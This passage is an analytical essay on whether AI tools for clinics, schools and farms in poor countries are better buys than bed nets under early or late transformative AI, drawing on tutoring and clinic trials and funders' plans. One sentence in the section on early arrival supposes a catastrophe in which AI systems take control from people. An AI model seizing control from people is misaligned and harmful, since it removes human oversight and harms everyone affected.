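Only 64% of the pupils offered the programme and 50% of the comparison group took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain when they allowed for this in several ways, but leaving out the largest school cut the effect to 0.16. They also found a gain of 0.21 on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, so the pupils had probably learned more than how to answer the researchers' questions.

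De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of sessions could add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. This assumes that the thirtieth week helps as much as the fifth, which a six-week trial can't test. A much smaller gain is a safer assumption.

Rori is a maths tutoring chatbot that pupils use on WhatsApp. It has more than 500 short lessons and uses language models to understand pupils' replies. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of 11 schools in Ghana over about seven months in 2023. Pupils at five schools used Rori for an hour a week during study periods, while pupils at the other six had the same maths lessons but no Rori. On a 35-question test, the Rori group improved by 5.1 marks and the others by 2.1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that Rori cost an extra $5 or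 so per pupil a year.

The team assigned whole schools at random but analysed the 477 pupils as if it had assigned each one separately. That makes the result look more certain than it is, because one excellent head teacher can raise the scores of a whole school. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between schools, the p-value would rise from under 0.001 to about 0.06. One of the researchers works for Rising Academies, the school network that created Rori. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes plans for a much larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, which should give a better answer.

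The strongest of these trials took place in Sierra Leone. In late 2025, Google and Fab AI randomly chose 24 of 48 maths classes to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The other 24 kept their standard lessons, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Gemini replaced ordinary class time, so extra hours of maths can't explain the gain. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, about 93% of the 1,763 pupils took the final test.

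The average gain was 0.258 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers and more structured lessons, which may have contributed to the gain. Google was testing its own product, although it published its analysis plan beforehand.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The pattern Google and Fab AI report implies that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among stronger and better-off pupils in Nigeria. Raising the average isn't enough if these tools are meant to help the children who are furthest behind.

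Two months after publishing these results, Fab AI received its Gates Foundation grant for small classroom models. The trial used two of Google's most capable models at the time, so the smaller models will need their own trial.

### When AI does the pupil's work

A trial in Turkey, a middle-income country, shows how AI tutoring can go wrong. Researchers put nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils into three groups for maths practice, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only ordinary materials such as textbooks.

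Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils with textbooks and no AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without the chatbot, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than the textbook group.

The trial covered only four sessions, so the size of the loss may not apply to a year of use. It is still good evidence that a pupil's success while using a chatbot is a poor guide to how much they have learned. It also puts the African results in context, because the Turkish comparison group practised too, and even the careful tutor produced no gain over that group.

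How pupils use AI probably explains much of this. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 American undergraduates, half of whom could use AI while studying a new topic. Those with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, when nobody could use it. Students who asked AI for explanations kept more of their advantage than the few who had it write their essays, although this may be because different kinds of students chose to use it differently.

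Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI use lowered exam scores, mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as much time on their homework as non-users scored just as well in the exam.

Teachers can prevent some of this. In Sierra Leone, where teachers planned and led the lessons, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get the answer. Pupils who can choose whether to use a tutor may rarely do so. LA School Report describes a trial at 18 schools in Tennessee in which pupils consulted the AI tutor Khanmigo after only 17% of their mistakes and learned no more than pupils without it.

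Giving AI to teachers instead of pupils isn't necessarily safer. FutureEd reports that engagement fell in a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools. One of the researchers thinks teachers were using AI to produce materials with very little input of their own. Lesson-planning tools may be cheap, but this result is a reason to test them before giving them to every school.

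| Trial | Comparison group | Length | Result | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | Normal lessons, no extra sessions | 6 weeks | +0.31 overall, +0.24 in English | End of programme |
| Ghana, maths | Normal lessons and study periods without Rori | About 7 months | +0.36 | End of programme |
| Sierra Leone, maths | Standard lessons for the same class time | 8 weeks | +0.258 | End of programme |
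| Turkey, maths, ordinary chatbot | Practice with textbooks | 4 sessions | 17% lower score | After practice, without AI |
| Turkey, maths, hints only | Practice with textbooks | 4 sessions | No difference | After practice, without AI |

None of these results shows whether pupils still knew more a year later. Google and Fab AI leave the question of lasting effects to future research, and the American follow-up came after only one week.

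### One season or forty years

A monsoon forecast sent in spring can affect a family's food and income the same year. A chatbot's advice about a pest may save a crop within weeks, while advice about improving the soil could take several seasons to help. Tutoring raises test scores quickly, but most of its economic value would come from pupils' higher pay as adults.

Suppose a 15-year-old gets an AI tutor in 2027, starts work in 2030 and retires in 2072, and the lessons raise her pay by the same amount every year until transformative AI makes the advantage worthless. If that happens at the end of 2031, she will have had two of the 42 years of higher pay, or about 5% of the benefit. If it happens at the end of 2044, she will have had 15 years, or about 36%. A farmer who gets good forecasts from 2027 will have used them for five monsoons by the end of 2031.

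| Tool | First benefit | How long the benefit lasts | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Same season | Only while good forecasts continue | Whether farm profits rise |
| Farm chatbot | Weeks to one season | While farmers use it, or longer if they learn a better method | Whether advice raises yields and income |
| AI tutor | Test scores within weeks, higher pay after several years | Possibly a whole working life | Whether pupils keep what they learned |

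Early arrival therefore reduces the value of tutoring much more than the value of forecasts. If arrival is late, tutoring has an advantage because a funder pays for the lessons once and the pupil may benefit for decades, whereas someone has to pay for a new forecast every year. This advantage disappears if the pupil forgets most of the material by the next school year.

The example may understate the value of education because, as with deworming, AI's effects could take years to reach poor countries. Pupils who read well may also be better able to use AI. But a funder who expects AI to arrive early could no longer justify an education programme by forty years of higher pay, and would need to argue for it on grounds like these.

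Funders can also learn from a farming programme sooner than from an education one. One season is enough to measure a harvest, although the Telangana floods show why two or three are better. Nobody can measure the adult earnings of Sierra Leone's 13-year-olds until the 2030s, and by then the Gates Foundation will have spent the education money in its AI pledge. A cheaper and much earlier check would be to retest the 1,423 pupils there who took both maths tests, as long as the comparison classes haven't started using Gemini in the meantime.

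## What would these grants be worth if transformative AI comes late?

If transformative AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s or later, a clinic aid or farm chatbot that comes into use in 2027 will have well over a decade to help people. Those extra years make the grant worth more, but bed nets will also keep preventing malaria as long as they are funded. The tool is therefore the better grant only if it does more good per dollar than the nets, and nobody can yet tell whether it does.

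### Two routes to late arrival

AI progress might slow because investors stop paying for data centres, governments agree on limits, or researchers hit a problem they can't solve. AI in 2040 would then be only moderately better than today's. Little that happened in 2026 suggests a slowdown, since the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast. But a foundation that plans to keep spending until 2045 can't rule one out.

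The other possibility is that AI keeps improving while hospitals, companies and governments take decades to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to rise quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

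Classing Kapoor and colleagues' view as late-arrival is an interpretation, because they give no date and already call advanced AI transformative. That reading fits if "arrival" means that AI's effects have spread through society, not just that someone has built a model capable of causing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which it describes as transformative but still "normal" technologies.

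They also don't treat the delays as permanent, and want to know how drug testing could become faster, perhaps through more computer simulation. A funder who agrees has a reason to pay for trial sites and regulators, because those would bring the benefits sooner.

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. AI is spreading much faster. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

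In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Both figures are probably higher now. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a clinic around one. Factories similarly had to change their layouts to get the full benefit of electric power, which took a long time.

The World Bank's growth estimates apply to a world in which AI is useful but not yet transformative. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth rate of developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. If that lasted fifteen years, their economies would be about 12% larger than without AI's boost. Even with that large gain, a country like Malawi would still need help with malaria.

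If AI capability slows, a clinic's AI software from 2027 may still be close to the best available in 2037, and the programme's main job will be to use it well. If capability keeps rising, the clinic will want to replace its AI model several times, and the trained staff and digital records will outlast any version of the software.

### Eight dollars per treatment failure avoided

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of running the model at four cents a patient, or $40 for 1,000 patients. Their best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so running the model cost roughly $8 for each failure avoided.

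The range around that figure is wide. At the favourable end of the interval, there are 13 fewer failures per 1,000, and each failure avoided would cost about $3. At the other end, there is one more failure per 1,000, so the clinic would spend $40 and its patients would be slightly worse off. The true benefit may be zero, in which case the spending would not be worthwhile at any price.

Savings on antibiotics of between 4 and 25 cents a patient may have covered the cost of the model. But the researchers looked for those savings only after the trial, and they caution that they hadn't calculated the total cost of owning the system.

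That total could be much larger than four cents a visit. Penda already had electronic records, computers and a team that audited its clinicians' work. A clinic with paper records would need an electronic records system, devices, training and technical support. It would also need staff time, since consultations took slightly longer with the tool, although the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

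As an invented example, suppose a clinic with 20,000 visits a year spends $30,000 to set up the system and $5,000 a year on support, connectivity and replacement devices. The table shows how the cost changes if the tool works as well as it may have at Penda.

| What the estimate includes | Cost per visit | Cost per failure avoided (5 fewer per 1,000) | Cost per failure avoided (13 fewer per 1,000) |
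|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | $0.04 | $8 | $3 |
| All costs, used for 3 years | $0.79 | $158 | $61 |
| All costs, used for 15 years | $0.39 | $78 | $30 |

If transformative AI comes late, the cost per visit in this example roughly halves, because the clinic spreads the set-up money over five times as many visits. The yearly costs recur, so they can't be spread this way. A rural clinic with the same bills but only 5,000 visits a year would pay $1.44 a visit even over 15 years, or $288 for each failure avoided.

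The price of the model could also rise. The World Bank warns that AI companies are charging less than their costs to win customers, so the fall in prices may not last. In the 15-year example, a tenfold rise in the model's price would raise the total from 39 to 75 cents a visit.

### What a comparison with bed nets would need

Most treatment failures are much less serious than a death. Of the 196 failures in the trial, at most 31 involved a hospital admission or a death. So neither $8 nor $78 is directly comparable to the much larger sum it takes to save a life with bed nets.

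GiveWell's estimates for bed nets, and for the preventive malaria medicine that young children take during the rainy season, depend heavily on deaths prevented. To compare the clinic aid with its current figures, an analyst would need:

- the full cost per visit in the clinics that the grant would pay for, including staff time and anything the government contributes
- the tool's effect on deaths, and on illness weighted by how severe it is and how long it lasts
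- an allowance for the chance that the tool has no effect, applied as strictly as the allowances for uncertainty about the nets
- GiveWell's latest estimate for additional nets or medicine in a particular country, since malaria kills many more children in some places than in others
- a judgement about what would happen without the grant, because the clinic might buy the software anyway or another donor might pay for the nets.

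Even without these numbers, we can work out how well the tool would have to perform. If we assume, as a placeholder, that the malaria programme prevents one death per $5,000, the same money would pay for about 12,800 visits with the clinic aid at 39 cents each. The aid would therefore have to prevent one death in every 12,800 visits to match the programme on deaths alone.

Agweyu and colleagues recorded six deaths among about 9,700 patients, or about eight in 12,800 visits. The tool would therefore have to prevent about one death in eight. At the three-year cost of 79 cents, it would have to prevent about one in four, and at four cents, only one in 77.

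Six deaths are too few to give a reliable rate, and the trial provides no good evidence that the tool prevented any. The calculation also ignores benefits other than lives saved, such as shorter illnesses, which the nets provide too. But it does show how much the result depends on costs other than the model itself. A tool that costs four cents could be good value even if it rarely makes a difference, but at 79 cents it would have to be very effective.

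The clinic aid would have a better chance where patients are sicker, since the same number of visits could prevent more deaths.

Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. The Bank concludes that many governments should pay for only a narrow set of frontline tools with strong evidence. That advice is stronger if transformative AI comes late, because there is time to run trials before funding the tools.

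### Why good tools can fail in poor clinics

How much a country gains from AI depends partly on its ability to adopt and use it, however good the models are. This takes electricity, connectivity, skills and working institutions, which the World Bank calls "complements" to AI. Poor countries have much less of all of them.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Less than half | Nearly all |
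| People who use the internet, 2024 | About a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |

Clinics have similar problems. Fewer than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to *GenAI for global health* (Stake and Mateen, 2024), an opinion article sponsored by Stake's employer, Medtronic LABS. That figure is two years old and may have improved. Rural schools are a rough guide to internet access at rural clinics, and 68% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no consistent access in 2024.

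Stake and Mateen cite an estimate that it would take nearly $5 billion to give the region's health facilities reliable power. That is about five times the Gates Foundation's AI pledge, so no single AI programme will solve the problem. But besides running AI tools, reliable power lets a clinic keep vaccines cold and deliver babies at night with the lights on. Those benefits would hold whenever transformative AI arrives, and even if it never does.

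AI tools need more than electricity to be useful, as some of the World Bank's examples show. A tool that screened for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Kenya, an AI assistant gave small businesses advice over WhatsApp, but only those already doing well benefited, apparently because they were better at choosing which advice to follow and applying it.

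Fixing basic problems can help even without better AI. In Mali, improving the reliability of a mobile app for community health workers more than doubled the chances that they completed their minimum number of home visits.

Some AI tools can also work around missing infrastructure. Small models can run offline on a phone, and people without smartphones can use larger ones through text messages or voice calls. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan facilities, mothers who used PROMPTS, a text-message service from Jacaranda Health, learned more about their health and sought care more often. This suggests that funders don't always have to wait for better infrastructure, although text messages can't make up for a lack of drugs or nurses.

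The World Bank sees more promise in AI that makes predictions for government offices than in chatbots for frontline staff. Fewer people need training or devices to use such systems. In Sierra Leone, a tool that helped manage medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19%. Chatbots for clinic staff can't solve supply problems like this. The Gates Foundation's pledge, by contrast, is mostly for tools that teachers, health workers and farmers use directly.

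However, the World Bank sometimes overstates AI's benefits. It says an AI forecast in Telangana saved farmers as much as $560 each. This appears to be the monsoon forecast tested by Burlig and colleagues, who don't describe it as AI and found no clear rise in farm profits.

### Better health without faster growth

Over fifteen or thirty years, economic growth could matter more to poor people than any charity's programme. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) uses three "lenses" from development economics to examine how AI might affect growth. It doesn't focus on superintelligence, so its arguments are more useful if transformative AI comes late than if it comes early.

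The first lens, geography, is where Rethink Priorities expects AI to help most. Tropical countries have more disease, heat and poor soil, and AI could bring better diagnosis, new drugs, hardier crops and more accurate weather forecasts. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending. AI could make that research much cheaper, but drug companies will still prefer to work on diseases that rich people have unless someone pays them to work on neglected ones.

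AI could help or harm a country's institutions. For example, it can help an honest tax office find fraud or an authoritarian government watch its critics. Rethink Priorities also worries that demand for minerals such as cobalt will enrich corrupt elites, and that rulers who depend less on workers will have less reason to educate or listen to them.

The third lens is trade. Countries such as South Korea grew rich by moving people from farms into factories that made goods for export, and low wages helped them start. If AI lets factories run with very few workers in rich countries, companies will have less reason to build them in Ethiopia or Bangladesh. Call centres and basic programming may not offer another way to grow rich, since AI can do much of that work too.

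Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may be best at solving problems other than the main ones holding poor countries back. The World Bank is more optimistic, arguing that developing countries have more to gain from AI and less to fear than rich countries. It estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones.

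The World Bank's figure and the worry about trade could both be right, because the figure covers jobs that people have now, while the worry is mostly about factory jobs that may never be created. Evidence on outsourced office work is mixed so far. One large freelance platform reported a 39% fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025, while some studies have found no effect.

Mobile money shows that a technology can help people a great deal without making their country rich. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times. Rethink Priorities found much weaker evidence that mobile money made whole economies more productive, partly because most people used it for payments rather than to build up capital. Stake and Mateen cite M-Pesa as the kind of leap forward they hope AI will bring to health care. If AI follows the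 same pattern, health care may improve that much while economic growth stays about the same.

A funder that wants fewer children to die can still support AI tools that don't help poor countries industrialise, since bed nets don't do that either. If automation keeps these countries poor for longer, they will need both AI tools and bed nets for longer. The outlook for tutoring is worse. If transformative AI comes late, pupils have more years in which to earn higher pay, but better maths will raise their pay only if there are jobs that use it.

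Rethink Priorities advises funders to pair AI tools with spending on the systems that deliver care, and not to favour an AI programme just because it is new. Pairing makes the cost calculation harder. If the clinic aid costs 39 cents a visit and avoids five failures per 1,000, and the funder spends another 39 cents a visit on training and a better drug supply, the package has to avoid more than ten failures per 1,000 to be a better buy than the tool alone.

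The training and drugs might do nearly all the good by themselves. A trial could test this by assigning some clinics the tool, some the training and drugs, some both and some neither. If clinics with both do no better than clinics with only the training and drugs, the funder can drop the AI tool.

### Can an AI programme overtake bed nets?

The best reply to these doubts is that AI tools can improve, as Penda's did between its first and second versions. If transformative AI comes late, they will have many years to do so. A programme that does less good per dollar than bed nets in 2027 might do more by 2035.

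Suppose the nets do 100 units of good a year for a given budget, and an AI programme starts at 60 but improves by 8% a year. The AI programme overtakes the nets' annual good in its eighth year, but its total doesn't catch up until the fourteenth. If transformative AI comes in year five and ends the need for both, the AI programme will have done much less good than the nets.

The funder can reduce that loss by spending most of the money on nets and keeping the AI programme small until its results justify expanding it. The funder may learn almost as much from a pilot in 20 clinics as from a rollout to 1,000.

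The case for funding a tool early also depends on why the tool improves. If it improves mainly because AI companies release better models, a funder can buy bed nets until 2034 and then pay for the latest version of the tool. Early funding is worthwhile if the people running the programme learn things a new model can't supply, such as which alerts nurses ignore, how to fit the tool into a busy morning, or what local patients mean when they describe a pain.

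Comparing experienced and new users could separate the two explanations. In 2030, researchers could give the same up-to-date model to clinics that have used AI for three years and to similar clinics that are just starting. If patients at the experienced clinics get better results, and the new clinics take a long time to catch up, the early programmes have taught people something useful. If the new clinics do just as well within a few weeks, most of the progress came from the model.

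Researchers would also need to track patients' health and costs for several years against a comparison group. With each new version of the tool, patients' health should improve and the full cost per visit should fall. These gains should also appear in rural public clinics, and last after the grant ends and a health ministry starts paying.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on an AI tool's reasoning for a long time could erode health workers' skills, and a three-month trial is too short to detect this. Testing the same clinicians without the tool every year or two would show whether their skills are declining and how well a clinic would cope during a power cut.

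## What would these grants be worth if transformative AI comes early?

If transformative AI arrives by about 2031, an AI tool for clinics funded today may be useful for only two or three years before something better replaces it. Data, trained people, trial sites and drug regulators should stay useful for longer, because new medicines will still need testing on patients. How much any of this is worth depends on who benefits from early AI and whether it goes well.

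### Three ways early arrival could go

In the best case, AI makes the world much richer and healthier, and poor countries share in the gains. A clinic aid introduced in 2027 helps patients until about 2031, when a far better system replaces it. The funder gets four years of benefit instead of fifteen, but no patient is worse off. A trial site or a competent regulator could be worth much more in this case if it brings a cure forward by even a few months, though it would add little if the cure would have come just as quickly without it.

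AI could also create enormous wealth that mostly bypasses the poor. ONE Campaign's *AI risks making global inequality worse* puts Africa's share of private AI investment in 2024 at 0.05%, against more than 80% for the G7 countries. Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries again, after poorer ones had been catching up since 2000. The United States and China also have over 90% of the most advanced AI computing capacity, and Rethink Priorities warns that a country relying on foreign AI for its health or financial systems could come under pressure from its supplier.

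If transformative AI came early, general AI assistants would probably still reach many clinics, since serving one more user costs an AI company little. But the clinics would lack drugs, nurses and money, so bed nets would stay as valuable as they are now, and a good way to send cash to poor families could matter more than any chatbot.

Some of AI's profits may reach poor people through charity. In October, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced a pledge that would use gains on AI companies to buy bed nets. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects that billions of dollars in new donations could become available in the next few years. It is spending faster now partly because good organisations take time to grow. It also thinks the new money is as likely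 to be low or zero as to be much more than expected.

Finally, early transformative AI could lead to catastrophe, for instance if AI systems took control from people. Every grant would then be worth only what it had achieved beforehand. A bed net would have protected a child for a few years, while a new trial site might not have finished its first trial. None of these grants makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely.

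| Grant made in 2027 | Abundance reaches the poor | Abundance bypasses them | Catastrophe in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic aid | A few years of help, then a better system | Useful until a general assistant does the job | Up to four years of help |
| Recordings of local languages | Useful early on, less so as models improve | Useful for longer if companies neglect small languages | A few years of better tools |
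| Trial sites and regulators | Possibly very valuable, if they speed up cures | Valuable if someone pays for the treatments | Very little |
| Payment systems | A way to share out the gains | A way to deliver aid, if there is any | A few years of easier payments |
| Bed nets | Protection until a cure arrives | Protection for as long as donors pay | Up to four years of protection |

### How a tool goes out of date

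Suppose a charity gets a grant in January 2027 to build a Hausa-language AI tool for clinics. It chooses the best model it can afford, then spends six months building the software and fitting it to local treatment guidelines. A two-year impact study of the kind EVAH funds would then run until mid-2029, with results out in early 2030. A health ministry that has sensibly waited for those results signs a contract in 2031, four years after the charity chose its model.

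The Penda trial moved faster than this, but GPT-4o was still out of date when the results came out. If the length of task that leading models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in the three years between the charity's choice and the publication of its results. Task length is a poor guide to how well a model advises a nurse, but some relevant abilities would very likely have improved.

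By then the nurse may have a general assistant on her phone that understands Hausa, can read a photo of the patient's chart and knows the national guidelines. The charity can keep its tool useful by building the newer model into it, but the nurse may stop using the tool if she finds the assistant just as good. A very capable AI could even run the consultation itself.

Patients benefit when a general assistant makes a grant-funded tool obsolete. The funder loses only the credit for benefits that would have come anyway, so a fair estimate of the grant's value counts the help patients got before the assistant arrived, plus whatever the project left behind.

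A tool can cost much less per visit if the next tool can reuse some of its set-up. In the earlier example of a clinic with $30,000 in set-up costs, a tool that lasts only two years has a full cost of $1.04 a visit. If $20,000 of the set-up money went on computers, digital records and training that the next tool can use, the cost without that $20,000 is 54 cents a visit.

### What survives the tool

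A tool's interface, its prompts and any fine-tuned model will probably be worth little once a better general model exists. Jacaranda Health's fine-tuned Swahili speech model, for example, will lose its advantage once a general model makes fewer mistakes. The recordings used to train it will still be useful for training or testing later models.

That is the reasoning behind a coalition that the Gates Foundation launched in September. According to the foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), 60 AI companies, governments, charities and other groups have signed up to make AI work in more languages. In *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, Pollard (2026) reports that a model could now translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters had broken as saying she had "thrown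 away water". Mark Suzman told Pollard that the foundation would want this data "even if AI was frozen right now". He is right that the data would be useful even if AI didn't improve, but very fast progress could make it less valuable, because a much more capable model might learn a language from a few books and conversations. The coalition's five years end in 2031, about when that would become possible if transformative AI comes early.

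Medical data about people researchers have neglected may be harder to replace. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave the University of Cape Town $1.6 million for an AI platform that maps how genetic differences affect African patients' response to medicines. The platform could be obsolete in three years, but the measurements would still help doctors choose doses, including doses of drugs that AI hasn't designed yet. Even a highly capable model can't determine a patient's genes without a sample.

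Test questions with answers from local doctors also remain useful until every new model answers them correctly or has been trained on them. Digital clinic records do too, if the clinic can move them to another company's system. A government contract helps if it lets the ministry change models, but is a burden if it ties the ministry to an outdated one.

The habits staff form with current tools could help or hinder their use of later ones. Nurses who have learned to type full notes will get more out of the next tool, but any who have become used to dismissing alerts without reading them may ignore better ones.

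Data can also sit unused. In Dimagi's podcast interview *What Makes a Dollar Matter?*, Deena Mousa of Coefficient Giving explained why the funder had not started a separate programme on data for poor countries. Mousa wanted to know who would use the data and how it would improve their decisions. A funder should ask the same about datasets from an AI project, since it is easy to claim in a grant report that the data will outlast the tool.

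### Coefficient Giving's call for preparation

Coefficient Giving has addressed the possibility that transformative AI comes early more directly than the Gates Foundation has. In June 2026 it published *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth $10 million to $30 million in total. In the call, it concedes that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and growth doesn't focus on transformative AI. Deena Mousa announced the call. She leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI, global health and growth, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Deena Mousa*.

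The call covers preparation for a world that AI has changed drastically but not destroyed, with a particular focus on the global poor. It excludes AI tools for health, education and farming, which Coefficient Giving still supports through its regular grants and may cover in a separate call later. It also excludes catastrophic risks, which another of Coefficient Giving's funds handles.

| Size of grant | What it is for | Examples from the call |
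|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | Short research and writing projects | A map of which stages of drug development AI will speed up; a list of the public datasets AI would make most valuable |
| $100,000 to $1 million | New staff, larger studies or a very small organisation | Research on taxes in countries where wages shrink; a quarterly tracker of jobs in outsourced office work; a policy fellow working on faster trials |
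| $1 million to $10 million | Larger organisations and practical help for governments | A group that makes mobile internet cheaper; an audit of digital ID and payment systems, with money to fill the worst gaps; advisers who help redesign cash transfers |

The forum version of *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) adds the idea of an international body to bring AI's benefits to the poor, modelled on the Global Fund or the vaccine alliance Gavi. The call would fund a small team to work out how such a body might be governed.

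Two of the funder's four scenarios explain the interest in taxes and payments. If AI causes explosive growth, ending poverty could become technically possible, but somebody would still have to get the money to people. If AI instead prevents poor countries from creating the factory and office jobs they hoped for, their governments will collect less tax from wages just as more people need support. They might turn to taxes on sales, digital services or income from capital, all of which are hard to collect with a weak tax office.

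Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to know which scenario is most likely and expects to make "differentiated bets" on several. Its grants will last up to two years by default. It would rather fund people to work on a problem than fund academic papers with a fixed plan, and it is very unlikely to support research that has no clear way of informing a decision.

The sum is small, at 1 to 3% of what the funder has committed to GiveWell's recommended charities. The introduction mentions building trial and regulatory infrastructure in poor countries, but $30 million would not go far if spread across several of them. Most of the detailed examples are instead studies, advice and new policy groups. These could still be worthwhile, but only if they persuade richer institutions to pay for the infrastructure.

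Applications closed on 21 August, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. That isn't surprising, since applicants for the largest grants must submit a second, full proposal.

Some of its other spending fits the same purpose. It funds researchers in low- and middle-income countries to run trials of cheap, readily available medicines for local patients, as Cures Within Reach (2026) reported in February. On 3 December the funder also launched a much larger, $135 million fund to find new uses for drugs whose patents have expired. Kennedy and Klemin (2026) explain in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* that companies have little reason to pay for such trials because any rival can sell the drug. The fund will concentrate on late-stage trials, especially for diseases that are common in poor countries. It isn't part of the AI call, but hospitals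 that run these trials will be better prepared to test whatever AI discovers.

### When discovery is no longer the slow part

The scenario Coefficient Giving calls a "compressed 21st century" best explains its interest in trials. In this scenario, AI makes decades of biological progress in a few years and produces promising treatments for many diseases. Approval and delivery then become the main limits on how many people get better.

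The table below illustrates the arithmetic with made-up stages. The only real figure is the 7.5 years for trials, an average from an OpenAI paper on AI and biomedical research.

| Stage | Today | AI makes discovery ten times faster | AI also cuts trials to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a drug | 5 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clinical trials | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching most patients in poor countries | 5 | 5 | 5 |
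| Total | 18.5 years | 14 | 7.5 |

Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process by only about a quarter. If AI also cuts trials to one year, delivery takes up two-thirds of the remaining time.

More discoveries would also mean more drugs waiting for the same hospitals and officials. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, warns that the American regulator will have to handle an influx of new drugs without delaying them, while resisting pressure to accept weaker evidence. A regulator in a poor country would face the same influx with far fewer staff.

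Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI, shows how long testing still takes. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the company's plan to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, mainly to measure how much lung capacity they lose.

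The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients might get the drug between late 2029 and late 2030. Each patient takes part in the trial for only a year. Much of the remaining time is presumably spent finding patients, about seven per hospital, and then on analysis and official review.

Rentosertib had already been through earlier trials, but a drug that AI invents in 2029 would not finish testing until 2036 or 2037 at the average pace. So even if transformative AI arrives early, its medicines may come well afterwards. That delay would leave time for slow preparation to help, and patients would still need bed nets and existing drugs during those years.

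### Could AI make trials fast?

Dario Amodei thinks this picture may be too pessimistic. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. The essay's reasons, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2026), include recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites, unclear rules, and vials that must stay cold on their way to distant hospitals. For chronic diseases, the results that matter can take years to appear, however well designed the drug is.

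Amodei has a good point that more effective drugs can be tested on fewer patients, though. If a new drug raises the cure rate from 30% to 35%, researchers need about 1,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If it raises the rate to 90%, about ten in each group are enough. Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people.

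AI can also help with trial paperwork and recruitment. A Tufts University analysis of cancer trials, reported in Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026), suggests that this saves months. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company whose business is built on using AI this way. Saving six months would still leave the average drug with seven years of trials.

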